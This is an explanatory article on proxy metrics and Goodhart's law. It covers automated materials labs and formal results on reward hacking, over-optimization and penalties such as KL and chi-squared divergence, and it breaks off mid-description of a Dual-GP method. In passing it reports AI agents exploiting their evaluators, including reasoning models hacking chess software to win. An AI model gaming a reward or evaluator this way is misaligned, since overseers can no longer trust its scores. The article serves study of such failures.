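# Proxy objectives that misrepresent what an automated system is meant to measure

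## How raw observations become the number a system optimizes

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that an automated system optimizes in place of what its operators want. Robotic laboratories that search for better materials, programs that edit machine-learning code, and training procedures for language models all use proxy objectives. A computer proposes a candidate, an instrument or test returns data, software reduces the data to one number, and the computer looks for candidates that raise that number (or lower it, where lower is better).

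The *target* is what the people running the system want to find, make or achieve. The *raw observation* is the full record that an instrument or environment returns, such as a spectrum, an image or a video. A *scalarizer* is the function, usually written in advance, that turns this record into a single number, the *scalar metric*. When a system optimizes that metric in place of the target, the metric is a *proxy*.

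### One loop, from wafer to number

*Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving laboratory at the Japanese company NTT. The laboratory grows thin crystalline films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for high-voltage electronics, by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a slab of source material and the atoms settle on a wafer.

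Each round starts from four settings: the wafer temperature (30 to 700 °C), the plasma power, the argon flow, and the oxygen flow. The machine grows a film 55 nanometres thick. A person carries the wafer to a spectrophotometer, which shines light of many energies through the film and records how much gets through at each energy. The resulting curve, the transmittance spectrum, is the raw observation.

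A script then takes over. From the transmittance and the thickness it computes how strongly the film absorbs at each photon energy, and it locates the band gap, the energy above which absorption becomes strong. In a perfect crystal the absorption would drop away sharply below the gap. Disorder smears the edge into a tail that falls off roughly exponentially, so the script fits a straight line to the logarithm of the absorption there:

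ln α(E) = E / E_U + C

Here α is the absorption coefficient, E is the photon energy, C is a constant and E_U is the Urbach energy. A small E_U means a steep absorption edge and little disorder. Only E_U goes back to the search algorithm, so the constant, the band gap and the rest of the curve don't affect which wafer it chooses next.

The program adds the new result to its records, updates a statistical model of how E_U depends on the four settings, chooses the next settings and starts the next growth. If a growth fails and yields no E_U, the program records the worst value so far, which steers the search away from those settings. The process began with seven runs at different temperatures, and the algorithm chose the other 59. Run 56 reached an E_U of 182 millielectronvolts, compared with a previous best of 280 for sputtered films of this material, and a repeat at the same settings gave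 184.

### Why the search needs a single number

Finding the best candidate requires a way to rank them. One number per experiment provides a ranking, but two numbers usually don't. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, give the example of annealing, which can improve the mobility of charge carriers in a film while roughening its surface. They recommend using an algorithm to map the available trade-offs when requirements compete, but someone still has to choose among them.

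Reinforcement learning is built around a single number, the total reward. An agent receives numerical rewards as it acts, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions under which this is true, which they expressed as five axioms about preferences. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) explain the limits these axioms impose in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. The first axiom, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. It doesn't allow any two outcomes to be incomparable, even a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

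The same difficulty arises in everyday laboratory work. A scientist comparing a clean, ordinary film with a messy one that has an unexplained feature may be unable to rank them until someone finds out what the feature is, but the scalarizer, which reduces each observation to a single number, ranks them anyway.

### Choosing the next experiment

The NTT program uses *Bayesian optimization*, which chooses each experiment using a statistical model of the results so far, usually a *Gaussian process*. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Scanning Probe Microscopy*, Ziatdinov, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe the model as starting with every curve that might relate a setting to the score, assuming that nearby settings tend to give similar scores. Each measurement rules out the curves that miss the measured point, or that miss it by too much if the data are noisy. The remaining curves are close together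 near the measurements and spread out farther away. Their average is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty. A formula called the kernel sets how fast the similarity between scores fades with the distance between settings, and the program tunes it to the data.

An *acquisition function* then combines prediction and uncertainty into a priority for every untested condition. A common one, *expected improvement*, is the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far across the surviving curves, counting a shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 10. Condition A has a predicted score of 10.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its expected improvement is about 0.5. Condition B has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 3, so its expected improvement is about 0.76. The algorithm tests B, despite its 37% chance of beating 10, because B could beat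 it by much more than A could.

All of this uncertainty is about the value of the score, not whether it is the right score to optimize. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that Bayesian optimization "can only optimize the quantity that is provided to the surrogate model" (here, the Gaussian process). If the scalarizer is consistently misleading, more experiments make the curves bunch more tightly around misleading values.

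In microscopy, the model's input is an image patch of many pixels, and distance between raw pixel values is a poor guide to physical similarity. In *deep kernel learning*, a neural network therefore compresses each patch to a few numbers and a Gaussian process predicts from those, with both parts trained together. The microscope takes a quick image of the whole area, then slow spectra at a few points. The model learns which local structures go with high scores and proposes where to measure next. Ziatdinov and colleagues, who call the step from spectrum to score a "scalarizer", ran such a search on a film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric material divided into domains that each have their own direction of electric polarization. Their score was the area of the loop that the film's response traces as a voltage sweeps up and down. The choice of which loops to score determined where the microscope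 measured. The search concentrated around walls between domains of opposite polarization when the loops were recorded with the voltage on, and around other types of walls when they were recorded with it off.

In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026), the score is the intensity of an electron energy-loss spectrum integrated from 0.52 to 0.70 electronvolts. Integrating from 0.8 to 1.0 electronvolts instead gives a different map of the same specimen and, in Kalinin's view, a different scientific objective.

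A live experiment cannot compute the model's prediction error at places it has not measured, so in one set of trials Kalinin rewarded the controller for reducing the model's uncertainty. Because the trials replayed stored data, he could compare that reward with errors hidden from the controller. For deep kernel learning and for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a drop in uncertainty had little association with a drop in error at the same step. For a convolutional network the association was negative, so predictions could get worse as uncertainty fell. These results come from one specimen, and a step-by-step comparison may miss benefits that take longer to appear, but a rising reward in these trials was not evidence that the microscope was learning faster.

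### What the number leaves out

If a detector records four readings and a scalarizer averages them, the samples (2, 2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0, 8) both become 2. Any rule that receives only the mean must treat the steady signal and the single burst identically. Repeating each experiment a thousand times would not help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two equal means.

Switching to the maximum separates these two samples but merges (0, 0, 0, 8) with (8, 8, 8, 8). Every continuous function from four readings to one number gives the same value to some different sets of readings. A scalarizer is meant to merge readings, and whether this does harm depends on the target. The mean is enough for someone who wants to know the total light delivered, but it discards the variation that matters to someone who wants a steady lamp. Kalinin, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023) note in *Designing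 Workflows for Materials Characterization* that human microscopists' choices also depend on their goals, so a person studying mechanical properties and a person looking for strong electromechanical responses will pick different objects to examine.

Spectra with quite different peaks can receive the same score. A failed growth can also score the same as a very poor film if it is recorded as the worst value so far. That is defensible when the settings caused the failure. Wakabayashi and Otsuka warn against doing the same for broken measurements or communication errors, which carry no information about the material and may only require another measurement.

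*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that repeatedly edit the training code of a machine-learning model and keep edits mainly according to one task score. Improving one desirable behaviour of a model often worsens another, and the agent cannot tell from the score how an edit affected each. When the researchers began reporting both behaviours to the agent, after progress on the score had slowed, the share of proposed edits that improved both rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. In a trial on one model, however, supplying this information from the start narrowed the search to a single kind of fix, while an agent given only the score tried a wider mix of changes.

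### Misrepresentation and over-optimization

A number can fail its users in two ways, which need different remedies.

In *misrepresentation*, the number does not describe what the instrument observed. The burst that scores as a steady 2 is an example, and that score is wrong whether or not anyone is optimizing. A person can detect misrepresentation by checking whether the scores for a batch of observations, even a random one, reflect their contents. It can be fixed by keeping more of the observation or by reducing it to a number differently.

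In *over-optimization*, selecting for high values of a number breaks its link to the target, even if the number is accurate. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) examines a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and chooses average vehicle speed as the proxy, which is sensible under ordinary driving because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained a controller to maximize average speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under ordinary driving, though the speed readings were still correct. Inspecting a random batch of ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem, because it appears only under *optimization pressure*, meaning how hard a system selects for high values of the proxy. Detecting it requires a *gold measure*,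 a more expensive or more trusted measure of the target that is kept out of the optimization. This danger is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

A search for the highest score can make a flaw in the scalarizer more harmful. Suppose that the target is a steady lamp and that nearly all ordinary lamps are steady, so the mean ranks them correctly. A search for the highest mean will still select a lamp that gives (0, 0, 0, 40), with a mean of 10, over one that gives (9, 9, 9, 9), with a mean of 9. The mean doesn't measure steadiness, which rarely matters among ordinary lamps but determines the result of this search.

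Both failures get worse in an *unfamiliar regime*, meaning conditions unlike those for which people designed or checked the metric. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (Biswas, Funakubo and Liu, 2026), which proposes expert comparisons as a substitute for fixed metrics, traces the problem to analysis scripts written before the experiment begins. Such a script depends on its writer already knowing what form the results will take. For instance, NTT's absorption formula neglects reflection and interference, and the Urbach fit relies on an exponential tail but returns a slope even when the tail isn't exponential. Expected improvement adds to the risk because it is designed to favour conditions about which the model has little data, and those are often the conditions where nobody has checked the script.

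Biswas and colleagues go further, arguing in an introduction that misrepresentation, not a shortage of data, limits autonomous experiments. They do not measure this, and as a general claim it looks too strong, because a laboratory can be short of data and also be optimizing the wrong number. The NTT group fitted a random forest to its 66 runs to find out which settings mattered. The model explained 92% of the variance in the runs used to fit it but only about 43% in runs left out of the fit, which the group attributes partly to the small number of samples.

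In over-optimization, the system's own search for a higher proxy score leads it into unfamiliar situations. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers write rewards with typical behaviour in mind. In situations that typical behaviour rarely reaches, the proxy and the target can diverge by any amount without anyone noticing.

### What a good scalar metric gives

Scalar metrics can still be useful. In *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II*, Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020) found that in most studies of automated discovery, an expert had defined one narrow numerical objective. They regard this as a limit on how much the machines could be said to discover, but they also credit computer-guided selection with cutting the number of experiments by a factor of two to ten in some of the studies and a hundred to a thousand in others.

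Comparing methods fairly, or comparing one laboratory's speed-up with another's, also requires an agreed score. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports a contest between 50 experts and 50 runs of a Bayesian optimizer, all trying to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. The experts were ahead by 15% over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the optimizer's average had passed theirs, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions available, which none of the experts did.

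One number can be enough to optimize when people understand the phenomenon well. NTT used Urbach energy, a measure grounded in decades of optics research, and the group checked the result with instruments not used in the search. X-ray diffraction found a single crystal phase in the best film, with certain peaks about ten times stronger than in a film with an Urbach energy of 304. The same settings, without retuning, also produced single-crystal films on wafers of gallium oxide itself, which electron microscopy confirmed. According to Wakabayashi and Otsuka, people later applied by hand the tuning rules distilled from the data and lowered the Urbach energy to 163.

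Those checks support the metric as a measure of crystal quality, which was the group's target. When the researchers put electrical contacts on the single-crystal films, the resistance was too high for their equipment to measure, at 10 billion ohms or more. They regard that as promising for uses that need a nearly insulating layer. For a team that needed the film to carry current, the same result would have been a failure, even though the Urbach energy would have been just as low.

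## Goodhart's law and what has been proved about optimizing a proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law named after him in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The social scientist Donald Campbell had already made a similar point, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the two men with noticing the problem independently. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

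None of these versions is exact enough to prove. When a measure "ceases to be good", optimizing it could improve the target by less than the measure indicates, stop improving the target, or make the target worse. Which of these happens depends on how the proxy differs from the target and on how hard the system optimizes.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and its target:

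- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A basketball team that drafts on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get players who are less good than their height suggests.
- *Extremal*: the search moves into an unfamiliar regime where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage.
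- *Causal*: raising the proxy does not raise the target, because something else had caused both. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. This example is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

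Several of these can happen at once. Only the regressional kind is unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors did not expect to see the adversarial kind because they thought their models were too weak for it, but more recent AI agents do exploit their evaluators.

### The best of a thousand candidates

In a simple example of the regressional case, each candidate's proxy score is its target value plus an independent error, and the target value and the error each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

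The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Target and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The expected target value of the draw with the best proxy score is therefore about 2.3.

Anyone who took the score at face value would expect twice the gain they got. But a random candidate has an expected target value of 0, so 2.3 is still a large improvement, and it is about 70% of the 3.24 expected from selecting on the target directly. Searching more candidates increases the gain further. With a million candidates, the winner's expected score is about 6.9 and its expected target value is about 3.4.

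*Embedded Agency* suggests a Bayesian correction, which here means halving every score. This makes the forecast unbiased but doesn't change which candidate scores highest. The ranking changes only if some candidates have noisier measurements than others and so need a larger discount.

### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, as with a detector that sometimes gives a wildly wrong reading. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal distributions don't have this property and are called light-tailed.

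If the target value and the error are both normal with equal spread, a candidate with a proxy score of 20 most likely has a target value near 10 and an error near 10, because two large deviations are much more likely than one huge one. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x³, an error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 candidates, while a standard normal target value exceeds 10 about once in 10²³. Almost every candidate that scores 20 then has an ordinary target value and a huge error.

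The table shows the winner's expected target value for two kinds of error, both with variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks roughly as just described.

| Candidates searched | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 0.035 |

With the heavy-tailed error, searching a thousand times as many candidates destroys most of the benefit.

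Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the target and heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and that the target's tail is sufficiently lighter. If a system accepts only candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, their expected target value falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value grows without bound.

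*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also models the proxy as the sum of the target and an error. When the error is normally distributed, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the proxy and the target become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to indicate a lower target value.

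The assumption of independence matters as much as the assumption about tails. Kwa and his co-authors give a counterexample in which the target is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 for candidates whose target value lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Although the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every target value, the highest scores come almost entirely from candidates in that range, since only they can have a large positive error. The paper gives the limit of the top scorers' expected target value as zero. The correct limit is 1, because candidates near the top of the range need the smallest error to reach a given high score, but in either case the expected value does not grow without bound.

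To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and used one to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they could observe the scores but not the errors. They also doubt that the errors are independent of the target. Dependence would explain why Gao and his co-authors found that optimizing a reward model eventually did harm.

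*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws the stronger conclusion that the harmful case is a plausible default and that developers need a principled limit on optimization. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find in advance the point at which optimization starts to do harm. The error can also grow in any of the many directions that the proxy ignores. They seem right that this point is unknown, but that doesn't show that the harmful case is the usual one. It also makes the limit hard to set, because developers can't tell whether a given limit would stop optimization before it starts to do harm.

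### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy's error can also be systematic rather than random, as when the proxy omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine optimizes a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

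Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. While any omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives a condition under which the person's utility eventually drops below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition, *compactness*, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world bad. Diminishing returns can make this condition hold. In a simulated recommendation system, the designer valued advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two the proxy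 included, optimizing it eventually left total utility lower than at the start.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks that compactness is the wrong condition for the second. One of his examples has two goods, x and y, which he suggests reading as happiness and beauty. Their total value is x + y, neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Maximizing x alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This is a serious loss for someone who starts with 3 of each good, but a small gain for someone who starts with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether the proxy does harm. It also excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although proxies can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad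 things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so maximizing the proxy cannot reach a best state. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and any achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. Combined with the first theorem, this means that optimization eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds for the person who starts with 3 of each good and fails for the one who starts with 2. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives people a concrete question to ask about a proxy, namely whether they would be worse off than now if the attributes it omits fell to their floors. Like the theorems it builds on, this result covers only where optimization ends up, not how soon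 it gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the machine can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. Their other remedy is for the person to keep replacing the proxy. At each step, the person finds the attributes for which a given amount of resources matters most and least, and has the machine trade only between those two while holding the others fixed. Under further assumptions about the shape of the utility function and the resource limit, this process converges to the best possible state. Neth objects that it requires measuring every attribute and how much each one matters, and people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

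A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that the true objective does not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or move on to a terminal goal with a very large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever and never reaching the terminal goal, even though the terminal goal's reward is twenty times as large.

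### When a proxy is unhackable

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not serve the target. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy could rule this out entirely. They consider a set of *policies*, or rules for choosing actions in each situation. A proxy is *unhackable* on that set if it never ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them the other way round, though either may rank two policies equally.

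Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any increase in the proxy adds at least 1 to the owner's value, and leaving the kitchen uncleaned loses at most 1.

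That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. One policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. Their proxy rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 1.5. The proxy ranks the worse policy higher because small differences in probability allow small differences in proxy reward, which the true value of cleaning the kitchen can outweigh.

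Skalse and his co-authors prove that this is general. Their theorem covers any finite environment and any set of policies that contains an *open* region, meaning some policy along with every slight adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, meaning that one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets also contain open regions. If the set of policies is finite, however, non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

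The definition is very strict. One misranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever encounter it. The definition also counts obscure policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which do little harm. The researchers point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem rules out a proxy that is simpler than the target and safe under every possible form of optimization, so safety has to come from limiting either the available policies or the optimization.

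### The geometry of early stopping

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. The achievable occupancy measures form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces.

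Optimization starts inside the gem and moves in the direction of the proxy. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise. Eventually the path reaches a face and can't continue straight, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If this new direction points away from the true reward, as it may, the true reward starts to fall. The path turns again at each further face, and any of these turns could also make the true reward fall.

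This gives designers a rule for when to stop optimizing, provided they know the proxy is at most θ degrees away from the true reward. As the path turns, the proxy rises more slowly for each unit of distance. Once its rate drops below sin θ times the rate of an unobstructed step, at least one of the possible true rewards is falling. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, optimization should stop when the proxy is rising at half its unobstructed rate.

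The researchers tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, cliffs and trees, using randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this percentage does not estimate how often the same thing happens with proxies that people design. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but stopping early meant missing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule is designed to stop as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would still be rising. If the true reward is farther from the proxy than the designers thought, the guarantee no longer holds.

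### Staying close to a reference policy

Another way to limit optimization is to penalize a system for departing from behaviour that people already know. Developers do this when they train language models on a reward model. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here Q is the reference policy's distribution and P is the new one. The divergence is zero when they are identical. Training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a constant β times the divergence.

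Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any level of reward, however high, and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy achieves both. One such policy raises the combined probability of all outputs scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. The average reward rises by about c or more, but as t increases, the change affects so few outputs that the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the target is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so the policy has a very high proxy reward but is essentially no better than the reference policy.

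This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and the researchers think it more likely that training would increase the reward and the divergence together. A bounded reward also prevents the problem, but it can create another. For example, an agent that trades shares should avoid enormous losses, and capping its reward would remove the incentive to do so.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different penalty, based on a more practical definition of a good proxy. They require only that the proxy and the true reward be positively correlated over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing such a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. Average speed in the traffic simulator described earlier is correlated with the true reward in this way, and optimizing it leads to reward hacking.

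Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)]² / Q(x)

Dividing by Q makes the chi-squared divergence very large when a policy favours outcomes that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose that a policy follows its reference 99% of the time and otherwise produces an outcome to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Exploiting a heavy tail requires rare, extreme outcomes of this kind.

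A short calculation shows why chi-squared suits a proxy defined by correlation. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation. The true reward then equals r times the proxy plus a remainder that the proxy does not predict. Optimization may push this remainder down, but the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures limits how far its average can move:

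true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √[(1 − r²) χ²]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.5, a divergence of 3 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.16. With a divergence of 9, the bound falls to −0.6, so a true gain is no longer guaranteed. A stronger correlation allows a larger divergence before the guarantee is lost. The KL divergence gives no comparable bound when only the correlation and the variances are known. Laidlaw and his co-authors prove a guarantee of this general kind.

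They also base the penalty on occupancy measures, which take account of where the policy ends up. The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions, but slightly different actions can add up to very different situations. For example, a car that steers a fraction of a degree off course at every moment ends up in a ditch. The researchers estimated the divergence between occupancy measures with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar regulation and a language model, penalties on occupancy measures gave better true reward than penalties on actions. Chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties and were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

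The guarantee still depends on knowing the correlation. Estimating the correlation requires a gold measure for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and the estimate can be no better than that sample.

### More capable agents

Experiments had linked reward hacking to capability before most of these theorems appeared. For *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote flawed proxies by hand for several simulated environments and trained agents that differed in network size, training time and other respects. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings, and in some cases the true reward rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

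A sudden collapse in true reward may be hard to predict from the results of weaker agents. The geometry described by Karwowski and colleagues suggests one way such a collapse can happen. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the true reward falls when the path of optimization is deflected towards a different corner of the polytope that represents the possible policies, and the agent switches to a different policy. A small change in the proxy's direction can determine which corner the path reaches.

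Nine settings with hand-made flaws can't establish how common this is. Karwowski et al. later replaced the hand-made proxies with thousands of random ones and found that a fall in true reward was common but far from universal. Laidlaw et al. used some of the same environments, but with proxies that correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy. Optimizing those proxies without a penalty still produced a lower true reward than the reference policy did.

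### The case for proxies

People use proxies because they usually have no alternative. Nobody can write down a complete formula for health, good research or a helpful answer, and measuring the target directly, where possible, may take more effort than it is worth. Neth makes this comparison using the *ideal proxy loss*, which is the value of the best achievable state minus the value of the state that maximizes the proxy. In his example with two goods, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. If finding and maximizing the true utility would use up more value than that, the proxy is the better choice, even though maximizing it drives one good to zero.

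Proxies also work quite often. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a score that was half noise still delivered most of the available gain. Most of the random experiments run by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in true reward. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the most discouraging one described here, wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. That claim has become harder to make as agents have grown more capable. Maier and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software when they judged that they could not win legally.

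C. Thi Nguyen (2024) uses the term *value capture* for cases where people with rich and complicated values adopt a simplified metric in their place, such as a step count for health or a citation count for good research. As Neth reads him, Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the values it replaces. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion can be the whole explanation. Every proxy leaves something out, including the useful ones, so distortion alone cannot distinguish a harmful proxy from a helpful one. He thinks the harm lies in the results of maximizing the proxy.

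The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a runner comes to care only about her step count, but never pushes it far enough to hurt her health. On Neth's account, nothing has necessarily gone wrong. If the distortion of values is itself the problem, she has lost something even though her health is fine. Neth's version is easier to apply to machines, because it requires only comparing outcomes, but it covers less of how metrics affect the people who live by them.

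Neth's practical advice is to optimize the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. This requires less than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, since people need to know only whether the target is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, because the damage may appear long after the optimization that caused it, or the decline may have an unrelated cause. With an AI system, people must also be able to switch it off.

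## Peak-finding in automated spectroscopy

A proxy can misrepresent its target from the first measurement, before a system has pushed hard enough on it to over-optimize. One simple case is photoluminescence spectroscopy, in which a lamp or laser excites a material and an instrument records how much light the material gives off at each wavelength. In *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments*, Harris, Vasudevan and Liu (2024) used such spectra to show how a standard peak-finding routine can mislead an automated search, and they proposed a second statistical model to limit the damage.

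### One wavelength from a whole spectrum

The examples are hybrid compounds, crystals that combine organic molecules with an inorganic framework. Some, the hybrid perovskites, are useful in solar cells and light-emitting diodes. Their emission wavelength indicates the band gap, which determines what light a solar cell can absorb and what colour a diode emits. A laboratory that wants to tune the band gap therefore has good reason to use the emission wavelength as its scalar metric.

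Harris and colleagues took six spectra from a database, ran the find_peaks function from the free software library SciPy, and kept the wavelength of the tallest peak. This worked well for two spectra with a single dominant peak. In the other four, it missed a second, broad peak in one, a marked asymmetry in another, and a shoulder (a smaller peak that partly merges with the main one) in the remaining two.

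Peak-finding gave 415 nanometres for the asymmetric spectrum and 418 for one of those with a shoulder. The difference in photon energy is only about 0.02 electronvolts, so a search algorithm would treat the two materials as nearly the same. But their spectra have different physical causes. The asymmetry comes from self-trapped excitons, in which an electron and the hole it left behind distort the crystal around them, get stuck, and emit light over a wide range of lower energies. The shoulder comes from light emitted by the organic molecules. The asymmetric spectrum first appeared in a paper on white-light emission, but light at 415 nanometres alone is violet.

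The problem lies partly in how the analysis uses find_peaks. The function can return several peaks with their heights and widths, but the analysis keeps only one position. Recording the width as well would probably distinguish these two materials, but Harris and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a scalarizer that covers every known phenomenon, let alone unknown ones.

### A second model to check the first

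Their remedy, Dual-GP, leaves the scalarizer as it is and adds a second Gaussian process. The method works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a reference spectrum that the scalarizer handles well, either from an early measurement or from theory.
2. After each experiment, the scalarizer reduces the new spectrum to a score, and a separate formula measures how closely the spectrum resembles the reference.
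3. One Gaussian process learns how the score depends on the settings. The other learns how the resemblance depends on them and predicts it for untested settings.
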